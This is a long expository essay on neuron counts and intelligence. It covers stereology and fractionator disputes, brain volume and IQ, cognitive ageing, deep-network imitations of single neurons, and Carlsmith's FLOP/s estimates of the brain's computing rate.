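The prediction for the pilot whale comes from *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of the whales' hoofed relatives. Humans have twice as many cortical neurons as any other species in the table according to the fractionator, but stereology gives pilot whales many more than humans. The stereology result would count against the view that cortical neurons explain human achievements.

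Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the disagreement to undersampling. The earlier team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices of minke whale cortex and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per counting frame. But small samples should produce underestimates as well as overestimates. Uneven tissue doesn't explain the gap either. The new study divided the cortex into 148 blocks, and the densest had 4,510 neurons per milligram of grey matter. The earlier stereological total implies an average of about 11,300 per milligram, so even a sample taken entirely from the densest block would have given less than half that density.

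They also argue that the fractionator can't be losing cells, because the two methods roughly agree on the whale's other cells. Stereologists found 98 billion glial cells, and the new study found 133 billion non-neuronal cells, about a third of which would belong to blood vessels. But the 133 billion includes white matter, and the grey matter alone had only 47 billion. If the stereologists counted only grey matter, as studies of the neocortex usually do, they found more cells of every kind than the new study did, and the cause may be an error in tissue volume or a loss of nuclei during grinding. The fractionator result fits the pattern in related animals and is probably more accurate, but it comes from half of one whale's brain.

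### What a dinosaur dispute says about the correlation

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated the neuron numbers of extinct dinosaurs from the shape of their skulls and proposed that large predators such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared key cognitive features with monkeys and apes. Kai Caspar and colleagues disputed this in 2024. In 2025 Jensen and colleagues criticised Caspar's team and defended the number of forebrain neurons as the best available brain measurement for judging the cognition of birds and mammals. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues replied in December 2025 in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*.

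The two groups agree that nobody can reliably estimate a dinosaur's neuron number, but they disagree about living animals. Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron numbers are correlated with some abilities, but consider the correlation too noisy to predict what an animal can do. They say that none of the 16 papers Jensen's group cited as evidence of a close link used neuron counts. Most measured brain size, often relative to body size. Caspar's group knows of only one study that combined real counts with statistics that account for species being related. It found that birds with more neurons invent more new ways of feeding in the wild, but relative measures of the brain predicted this as well.

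Larger animals may need more neurons simply to control larger bodies, in which case a high count is weak evidence of intelligence. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body size explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals and about 90% among primates. They add that humans have about as many neurons as their body size predicts. This is compatible with a large human advantage, because the calculation uses a logarithmic scale covering animals of vastly different sizes, on which a threefold difference can look small. Gorillas, for example, are at least as heavy as people but have brains about a third of the size.

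If ability depends on the number of neurons, animals with more neurons should also be more able than others of their species. Caspar and colleagues report that this is true of guppies bred for larger brains, but that a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. They had also argued that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but are no more intelligent, and withdrew this argument after the new minke whale count.

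### Differences in organisation

Other researchers think comparing totals is the wrong approach. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) criticise the idea that the neocortex and its equivalents are on-board computers that differ between species mainly in overall capacity. In their view, thinking can't be neatly separated from sensing, moving and feeling.

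In *Beyond scaling*, Wack (2026) divides vertebrate intelligence into four levels, named after rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans, and argues that each depends on a different arrangement for sending feedback signals through the brain. If he is right, adding neurons to a rodent-type brain would never produce a primate-type one. His main biological evidence is that the density of channels in neurons' membranes follows a common rule in nine of the ten mammal species studied, while human neurons have fewer channels than the rule predicts. Wack thinks this saves energy that the brain spends on long-distance wiring.

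One exception among ten species is weak evidence for four levels of intelligence, and the paper is a theoretical proposal rather than a test. Mahon's review also makes sharp divisions look less likely, because she finds that the main types of cortical neuron, their electrical properties and the circuits they form are strikingly similar across mammals.

There is better evidence that organisation matters in general. Crows do sophisticated things with brains of 6 to 15 grams, although their densely packed neurons explain some of that. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, seems to have made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, no larger than a chimpanzee's. Unless its neurons were unusually small, it had perhaps a third as many as modern humans.

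Comparisons between species can't show how much of a difference in ability is due to the number of neurons, because evolution changed their number and arrangement together. Comparing people with one another avoids much of this problem, since all human brains follow the same basic plan.

### Brain volume and test scores

Researchers can measure living people's brain volume with MRI and compare it with their scores on intelligence tests. The first such study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51, and nearly all later estimates have been lower. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, the same as Pietschnig's 2015 review. Squaring that correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in scores is associated with differences in brain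 volume.

| Analysis | People | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Pietschnig's first review, 2015 | about 8,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Reanalysis of healthy adults from the 2015 data | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| UK Biobank, general ability from four tests | 18,426 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Nave and colleagues, 2019 | 13,600 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |

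The choice of studies and statistical methods explains part of the spread. Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their analysis with many defensible choices and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, three quarters of them no higher than 0.26. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, so even 0.24 may be slightly too high.

The quality of the intelligence test also matters. Gideon Nave and his colleagues found that brain volume explained only 2.1% of the variation in a test of reasoning, which implies a correlation of 0.145 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Their data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used the same source but combined four tests into one measure of general ability, which removes much of the noise in a single short test. *Genetic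 variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that this measure had a correlation of 0.276 with brain volume. If the reasoning test shared only about 28% of its variation with general ability, a correlation of 0.276 would fall to 0.145. Differences in what the two teams adjusted for may also have contributed to the gap.

A correlation of 0.24 is real but weak. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average. People with identical brain volumes would still differ almost as much as people in general, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points instead of 15.

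Women's brains are about 150 grams lighter than men's on average, and the Danish count found 16% fewer neocortical neurons in women. Yet the average difference in intelligence is very small or absent. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain compensate for the difference in size. If so, they can presumably also compensate for size differences between people of the same sex.

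### Counting the neurons of people with known IQs

It isn't clear how well brain volume indicates the number of neurons. Goriely saw no clear relation between volume and neuron number in five women, but Walløe and colleagues report that in the 94 Danish brains the number of neocortical neurons was the main influence on the size of other brain structures.

Stereologists compared neuron number with IQ in 50 men whose test scores from earlier in life were on record. IQ did not correlate with the number of neurons in the neocortex or with the number of glial cells, and it correlated only weakly with brain weight.

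This is the most direct test available of whether more neurons make a person cleverer. The result is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. With 50 subjects, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true value between about −0.28 and 0.28. If neuron number were as strongly related to IQ as brain volume is, a study of this size would fail to find a statistically significant correlation about three times in five.

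The size and wiring of neurons may matter more than their number. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* links higher IQ to larger dendrites in neurons from the temporal cortex. In other work on this region, people with higher verbal scores had thicker upper layers of cortex on the left side, but the neurons there were larger and further apart. A thicker cortex therefore does not necessarily contain more neurons.

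A study published in 2018 seems to show the opposite. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Erhan Genç, Christoph Fraenz and their colleagues scanned 259 people and found that the more intelligent ones had fewer dendrites in the cortex. Both results could be right, since one concerns the size of individual cells and the other is an estimate of how densely dendrites fill the tissue.

### Why number should matter at all

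In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that the two are related but asks a more basic question, which is how having 150 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would help someone solve a visual puzzle in under a minute. Storing more facts would hardly help, because such puzzles barely depend on facts. Storing more patterns from earlier puzzles doesn't explain the advantage either, because a genius who has never seen such a puzzle will still beat someone who has practised on thousands and remembers more patterns. Nor is it enough to say that a bigger brain has a bigger region for matching patterns, because that doesn't explain why a bigger region would be better at it.

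His preferred answer is that brains have more concepts to represent than neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. Researchers have found this arrangement, called superposition, in artificial networks. It makes concepts interfere with one another. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The best arrangement gives each concept its own combination of activity, with the three combinations spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel. Fully activating one concept then also produces a false signal for each of the other two, half as strong and opposite in sign. With a third neuron, each concept could have its own neuron and there would be no interference.

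Larger networks have less interference. If each concept is a random pattern across a group of neurons, the typical overlap between two patterns is one divided by the square root of the number of neurons, or 10% for 100 neurons and 1% for 10,000. Adding 50% more neurons, as in Alexander's comparison, would reduce the overlap by about 18%. He suggests that with less interference, a person could search through possible solutions more accurately before losing track of the problem.

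A friend of Alexander's offers a related explanation. A network with more adjustable parts can represent more kinds of relationship, much as a language with more words can express more. Having more parts than a task needs also makes learning easier. If a network has barely enough parts, only one setting of them may work, but a larger network has many settings that are nearly right, so it is more likely to find one.

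These explanations make it plausible that having more neurons helps, but they don't show that differences in neuron number explain why some people are more intelligent than others. They also suggest that each additional neuron helps less as the number grows. The friend doubts that English and Chinese differ in what they can express, since both have enough words, although a language with only five words would severely limit what people could say. Human brains may likewise all have enough neurons, which would fit the lack of a correlation in the 50 men.

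### When abilities peak

Different mental abilities peak at different ages. If ability depended mainly on the number of working neurons, and that number fell slowly from early adulthood, most abilities should decline together. For *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine tested 48,537 people online and reanalysed results from standard intelligence and memory tests. Speed at matching symbols to numbers peaked at about 18 or 19. Short-term memory was best at around 25 and began to fall at about 35. The ability to recognise emotions from photographs of people's eyes peaked in the forties or fifties, and vocabulary peaked later still.

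Slower reactions don't always mean slower thinking. In *Mental speed is high until age 60* (2022), Mischa von Krause, Stefan Radev and Andreas Voss analysed the response times of 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80 on a simple sorting task. They used a model in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough to decide. Her response time depends on how fast she gathers evidence, how much she requires, and how long it takes her to see the item and press the key. For example, someone who gathers 200 units of evidence a second and requires 100 decides in 0.5 seconds. If she becomes more cautious and requires 120, she takes 0.6 seconds, although she gathers evidence just as fast.

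Responses slowed from about the age of 20, but in the model this came from greater caution and slower perception and movement. The speed of gathering evidence fell only after about 60. This conclusion depends on the model correctly describing how people make such decisions, and it applies to easy choices, not hard reasoning.

*Humans peak in midlife* (Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski, 2025) combines published age trends for reasoning, knowledge, personality, emotional intelligence, financial literacy and several other traits into one index, which peaks between the ages of 55 and 60. Old people scored well below young adults when the weights favoured intelligence and the main personality traits, but about the same when a broader set of traits was used. The index measures how well equipped people are for demanding work, so it is weak evidence about the capacity of their brains. It does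 show that people can lose speed for decades while becoming better at what they do.

### Comparing ages and following people

All three studies were cross-sectional. They compared people of different ages at about the same time, so, as with the neuron counts, differences between generations can look like effects of ageing. For much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade. At that rate, 70-year-olds would score 15 points below 20-year-olds on the same test even if nobody's ability had declined. Hartshorne and Germine found a sign of generational effects in their own results. Vocabulary peaked in the late forties in the older test data, but in the late sixties or early seventies among the people they tested online.

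Longitudinal studies avoid this by testing the same people repeatedly. In the Seattle Longitudinal Study, which began in 1956 and retested its participants every seven years, most abilities showed little decline until about age 60. But people do better on a test they have taken before, and the psychologist Timothy Salthouse has argued that this practice effect hides real decline that begins in the twenties or thirties. Participants who are declining are also more likely to drop out, which makes the remaining group look healthier. Because cross-sectional studies tend to exaggerate decline and longitudinal studies tend to understate it, the true decline in reasoning and speed probably lies between their estimates.

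Scotland has unusually good records for separating ageing from lifelong differences. *Smarter Children Have More Gray Matter 60 Years Later* (Neuroskeptic, 2013) describes a study of 588 people who took an IQ test in 1947, at age 11, and had a brain scan at 73. Those with higher childhood scores had a thicker cortex in old age, and scores at 70 were no more closely related to cortical thickness than the childhood scores were. Much of the relationship must therefore have existed since childhood. If researchers had tested these people only in old age, they might have concluded that thinning of the cortex had caused the lower scores.

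### Does knowing more slow people down?

Michael Ramscar and colleagues (2014), in *The Myth of Cognitive Decline*, argued that learning causes some of the apparent decline. They trained computer models on different amounts of text to represent readers of different ages. The models trained on more text took longer to recognise words because they had more words to search through, although nothing in them had deteriorated.

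They similarly explained results on a standard memory test in which people learn pairs of words. Older adults do almost as well as young ones when the words belong together, like "baby" and "cries", but much worse when they don't, like "obey" and "inch". In Ramscar's account, older people have learned from decades of reading that "obey" doesn't help predict "inch", and they have to overcome that knowledge to learn the pair.

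The psychologist Zach Hambrick replied that only studies that follow people over time could show whether growing knowledge causes the decline. There are other reasons for doubt. Copying symbols against the clock needs almost no vocabulary, yet it is one of the first abilities to decline. Among people of the same age, those who know more words tend to reason better, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that they would reason somewhat worse. Ramscar's explanation probably accounts for part of the slowing in tasks that involve words and names, but not for the general decline in late life.

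### Could losing neurons explain the decline?

Comparisons between individuals give a rough estimate of how losing 2 to 10% of one's cortical neurons over adult life would affect ability. Among the 43 brains in the Brazilian count, the standard deviation was about 17% of the average number of neurons, so a 10% loss is about 0.6 standard deviations and a 2% loss about 0.12. If neuron number were related to ability as strongly as brain volume is, with a correlation of 0.24, losing 10% of one's neurons would lower IQ by about 2.2 points and losing 2% by about 0.4. Even with a correlation of 0.4, the highest anyone has seriously proposed for brain volume, a 10% loss would lower IQ by only 3.6 points.

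The measured differences are much larger. In cross-sectional studies, people in their seventies typically score at least one standard deviation, or 15 points, below people in their twenties on tests of speed and reasoning. Even if a third of that gap came from generational differences, the remaining ten points would be several times the drop expected from neuron loss. The calculation is crude, because losing neurons from a mature brain may do more harm than never having had them, and the loss may be concentrated in especially important regions. But the direct count in 50 men gives no reason to think the assumed correlation is too low.

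Other changes in the ageing brain, such as the loss of synapses and the shrinkage of white matter, are more likely explanations. Walløe and colleagues also report that the number of oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate axons, falls by 27% over adult life. Poorer insulation would reduce speed before it affected knowledge, which matches the order of decline in the tests.

Neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how large parts of the brain respond, could also have large effects even though few cells produce them. *Locus coeruleus cellular and molecular pathology during the progression of Alzheimer's disease* reports counts of neurons in the small cluster that supplies the brain with noradrenaline. The subjects ranged from healthy old people to patients with Alzheimer's disease. Those with fewer of these neurons had done worse on a set of 17 cognitive tests before they died, with a correlation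 of 0.7. The number of neurons was not significantly related to age. Most of the correlations with test scores remained when the researchers excluded people with dementia.

The same disease was damaging other parts of these brains, so that result doesn't prove that losing the cluster caused the poor scores. But it suggests that illness accounts for some of the decline attributed to normal ageing. If one old person in eight had hidden Alzheimer's disease, as in the Brazilian collection, and it had lowered their scores by 12 points, the group's average would fall by 1.5 points. By the calculation above, the average would fall by about as much if everyone lost 7% of their neurons.

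## From single neurons to the whole brain: estimates of computing rate

A neuron count gives every neuron the same weight, although a granule cell in the cerebellum has a handful of inputs and a large neuron in the cortex has thousands. To turn a count into a hardware requirement, a forecaster also needs to know how much computation each neuron does. Nobody can measure that directly because, as Carlsmith explains, no existing technique records the input to all of a neuron's synapses at once, so researchers can't compare a living neuron's full input with the spikes it sends out. Some study simulated neurons instead, because a simulation records both completely.

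### Imitating one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from a deep layer of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal neurons are the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. The model splits the cell's dendrites into many small compartments and calculates the voltage in each. The researchers fed it random spikes through synapses all over its dendrites and recorded its response. Then they trained artificial networks to predict, from the incoming spikes alone, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

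The researchers first tested the method on a much simpler model neuron with 100 synapses, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with a single unit imitated it almost perfectly. The pyramidal neuron was far harder to imitate, and none of the ordinary networks they tried was good enough. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network of seven layers, each with 128 units. In this kind of network, each layer combines the outputs of the layer below over a series of successive moments. The version published in the journal *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain research centre where the work was done, estimates that imitating one biological neuron takes 600 to 900 simple units, which matches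 five to seven layers of 128.

The measure of success was the "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The seven-layer network reached 0.991.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels at excitatory synapses. They pass much more current when the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on what neighbouring synapses have just received. When Beniaguev and his co-authors removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one layer of 128 units was enough.

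They warned that the size of their network was only an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because a better search might find a smaller network that did as well. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a unit that matched the same simulated cell about as accurately with far fewer parameters. The unit holds about 20 numbers in memory, each fading at its own rate, and updates them every millisecond. A convolutional network has no such memory, so it has to process the recent inputs again each time.

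| Type of network | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, an older design with memory | 266,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| Leaky memory neuron with inputs grouped by branch | 8,000 |

The simulated neuron was the same in every case, yet the most efficient imitation had less than a thousandth as many parameters as the original imitation. The number of parameters therefore depends heavily on how well the imitation's design suits the task. The cell is still more complex than a simple switch, since the predictions became much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer that let inputs interact in complicated ways.

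### Human neurons and rat neurons

A later study by the same Hebrew University group used the method to compare species. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, posted as a preprint in January 2025 and published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026, modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons. Instead of looking for a network big enough to imitate each cell, they gave every cell the same three-layer network and measured how badly it did. They turned the AUC into a score called the Functional Complexity Index (FCI):

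FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is log10 100, which is 2. A cell that the network imitates with an AUC of 0.999 scores 0, since log10 1 is 0, and a cell with an AUC of 0.9 scores 1. The network reached an AUC of 0.99763 on one rat neuron. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 2.37, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.375. Dividing that by 2 gives a score of 0.19. A human neuron from the same part of the cortex had an AUC of 0.99277 and scored 0.43.

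The human neurons averaged 0.380 and the rat neurons 0.224. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data released with the study, lists a score for each cell. The two groups don't overlap, since the lowest human score was 0.315 and the highest rat score was 0.251. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for the human neurons and 0.997 for the rat neurons. The network therefore predicted both very well, though it was about twice as far from a perfect AUC of 1 on the human cells.

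Differences in size and synapses explain why the human cells scored higher than the rat cells. The total surface area of a cell's dendrites explained 74% of the variation in scores. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Human synapses have more NMDA receptors, and these respond more steeply to voltage. Giving a cell either feature alone raised its score slightly, while giving it both raised the score a good deal. When about 35 synapses were active at once, a dendritic branch switched from a weak response to a very strong one if the synapses were human, but not if they were rat.

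The models have one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse for each micrometre of dendrite, so cells with longer dendrites also have more inputs, and the FCI probably reflects this in part. The scores also depend on the network used, although the ranking of the cells stayed much the same with shallower and deeper networks. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review from the same group, compares one human cell with one rat cell and reports that the human cell was harder to imitate at every network depth. More seriously, the simulated dendrites lacked the sodium and calcium channels that real dendrites use to produce their own spikes, because well-tested models of these are rare. Nobody knows how adding them would change the gap between the species.

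The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, says that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals" and may be "uniquely powerful". But the study compared them only with rat neurons. Chimpanzee or elephant neurons might score as high as human ones. If they don't, the greater power of human neurons would help explain why neuron numbers predict the abilities of different species so imperfectly.

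### Does the brain use this complexity?

The main objection to all this work is that a system can be hard to imitate without being able to do much. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Similarly, a neuron's response to thousands of random inputs may be complex in ways that make no difference to what the brain achieves. ELSC concedes this about the original study, saying that future work will determine which of these capabilities the brain uses.

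Beniaguev and his co-authors proposed testing this by training a single pyramidal neuron to do a useful task that normally takes a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith would count success as very strong evidence that simple models underestimate neurons. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Researchers can also build networks from complex units to test what the added complexity contributes. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses units like those of Spieler and colleagues, and varies the memory inside each unit separately from the number of units. According to its title, the benefit of matching a network's connections to the layout of its sensory input depends on how complex the units are. Such experiments can show what complex neurons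 would be useful for, but not whether the brain uses them that way.

### What Carlsmith was trying to estimate

Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the most thorough attempt to estimate the whole brain's computing rate from its neurons. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software.

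This is different from asking for the smallest number that would be enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have seen is an old one across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, it isn't clear what its "equivalent" in bricks would mean. For the same reason, Carlsmith doesn't claim to have found the number of FLOP/s that a brain is equivalent to.

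He used four methods, and summarised the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

### Adding up the spikes

He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. Most of these signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the calculation multiplies three numbers.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
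|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The low estimate is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13, and the high one is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17. The best-supported synapse counts are between 1 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^14, which would lower the top of the range to about 3 × 10^16.

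The firing rates are far below the 100 or more spikes a second that neurons can reach, because spikes use a lot of energy. One analysis that Carlsmith relies on found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 a second would take more than the whole body uses. Recordings from living brains can suggest higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the many that rarely fire.

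One FLOP per spike is enough if the spike's only important effect is to raise or lower the next cell's voltage by a set amount, because the computer then does only one addition. It doesn't need to multiply by the synaptic weight, as artificial networks do, because a spike either happens or doesn't. The higher figure of 100 allows for complications such as the rise and fade of a synapse's effect over some milliseconds, for which one researcher allotted 40 FLOP.

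A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. A simple integrate-and-fire model takes 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, whose equations describe the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons, that is 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so even a fairly detailed model of firing is close to the top of the range.

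The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Carlsmith thinks that another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike is probably enough, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. He argues that other kinds of signal add little. Neuropeptides, for instance, are large molecules that drift between cells and affect whole groups of them, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them. If learning and these other signals each required as much computation as ordinary signalling, the total would triple, an increase of only about half an order of magnitude.

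Carlsmith also considered how much extra computation dendrites would require. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and that each addition takes 1 FLOP and each more complicated operation takes 10. A model that adds up all the inputs and applies one such operation needs 1,010 FLOP. A model with ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own operation before passing the result on, needs 1,120. The second model can do more interesting computations with only 11% more FLOP, but this assumes that both models run equally often. If the branches need updating every millisecond, and the synapses only when a spike arrives, the computation required could rise a hundredfold or more.

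The network that Beniaguev and his co-authors trained does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplied this by 100 billion neurons and got 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range. He didn't treat this result as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might do the same job.

Work by Spieler and colleagues three years later supports his caution. If their 8,000-parameter unit uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, it needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, and 100 billion such units need 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Even that is too high for a human brain, because four fifths of its neurons are tiny granule cells with few inputs. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone, the total is about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Human neurons would probably need larger units than the rat neuron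 did, but these estimates remove most of the apparent conflict between the complexity of neurons and Carlsmith's range.

The requirement could also be lower than 10^13. Neurons are noisy and many of them do similar things, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. In a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach, very different combinations of synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythm. The brain also evolved under limits on space and energy, without the chance to start again with a better design.

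These estimates do not mean that researchers understand how to model a brain. They have had a wiring map of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, and simulating its 302 neurons at a generous million FLOP/s each would take only 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which any phone can supply. Computing power was therefore not the obstacle, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

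### Scaling up from the parts we can copy

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The FLOP/s the computer needs for that job are then scaled up to the whole brain, without analysing individual cells.

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing rate by scaling up from the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye that first processes what we see. He assumed that the retina detects edges and movement, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether you compare mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. But the retina also does things Moravec left out, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different levels of light. Neural networks that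 predict the spikes it sends to the brain may need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith was very unsure of these figures, and suspected that the networks use far more computation than the task requires.

His other example is the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to label a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The classifier makes mistakes that people don't, so Carlsmith supposed that matching people fully might take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If it devotes 1% of its capacity to this sort of task, then 10^12 FLOP/s corresponds to 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

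Carlsmith called two of these inputs, the factor of 100 and the 1%, "very made-up". Other values he considered reasonable give answers from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The mechanistic method gives nearly the same range, but this agreement is weak evidence when the person choosing the inputs already knows the mechanistic estimate.

### The energy limit

Physics offers a way to set a ceiling. The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated how much people remember) showed that erasing one bit of information must use at least kT ln 2 of energy. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is 310 kelvins, so the minimum is

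1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing 20 by 3.0 × 10^-21 gives about 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased a single bit. If each erased eight bits, the limit would be about 10^21, and with the circuits that chips use today it would be about 10^19. (Carlsmith also cites a 2016 estimate of 1.6 × 10^22, which used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. That is less than half of what the formula gives at body temperature.)

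This limits what a computer could do on 20 watts, but it doesn't strictly limit the computation needed to replace a brain, because the brain doesn't work by doing FLOP. A process can erase few bits and still take many FLOP to simulate. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, because most of the experts he asked about this were confident that it doesn't, and the other methods mostly give much lower figures.

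Brains also seem to be far from perfectly efficient. One study that Carlsmith cites found that neurons and synapses use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. If that held for all 20 watts the brain uses, it would process between about 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^16 bits a second. Bits are not FLOP, but these figures make a requirement of 10^21 FLOP/s look improbable.

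### Communication

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. It assumes that extra calculating power adds little if a system can't move information fast enough to use it. Christiano loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity is no better than that of a V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and could do about 10^14 FLOP/s. On this reasoning, the brain needs no more than about 10^14 FLOP/s.

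AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a much higher estimate. It counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimates that the brain makes 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 steps a second. On a standard test of this kind of processing, eight supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per step. The same ratio would give the brain roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But that ratio reflects what engineers wanted supercomputers for, and there is no reason to expect the brain to have evolved the same one. Carlsmith mentions both estimates but did not check them.

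### His conclusion

| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, from neural networks that model the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgements, and he stresses that there is no consensus among experts. He also suspects that the people he interviewed leaned towards low figures.

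The phrase "more likely than not" allows almost a 50% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s isn't enough. He also estimated only what would be sufficient, so a computer that matched people with 10^12 FLOP/s would not prove him wrong.

### Copying a brain and matching one

Other published figures cover a much wider range, mostly because people were answering different questions. AI Impacts lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, though it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. Carlsmith found some even higher estimates.

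| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Match the brain, judging by the retina | 10^14 |
| Eric Drexler, 2019 | Match the brain, judging by AI systems | below 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Match the brain on any cognitive task | probably 10^15 or less |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copy the spiking of every neuron | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Copy the electrical activity inside neurons | 10^22 |
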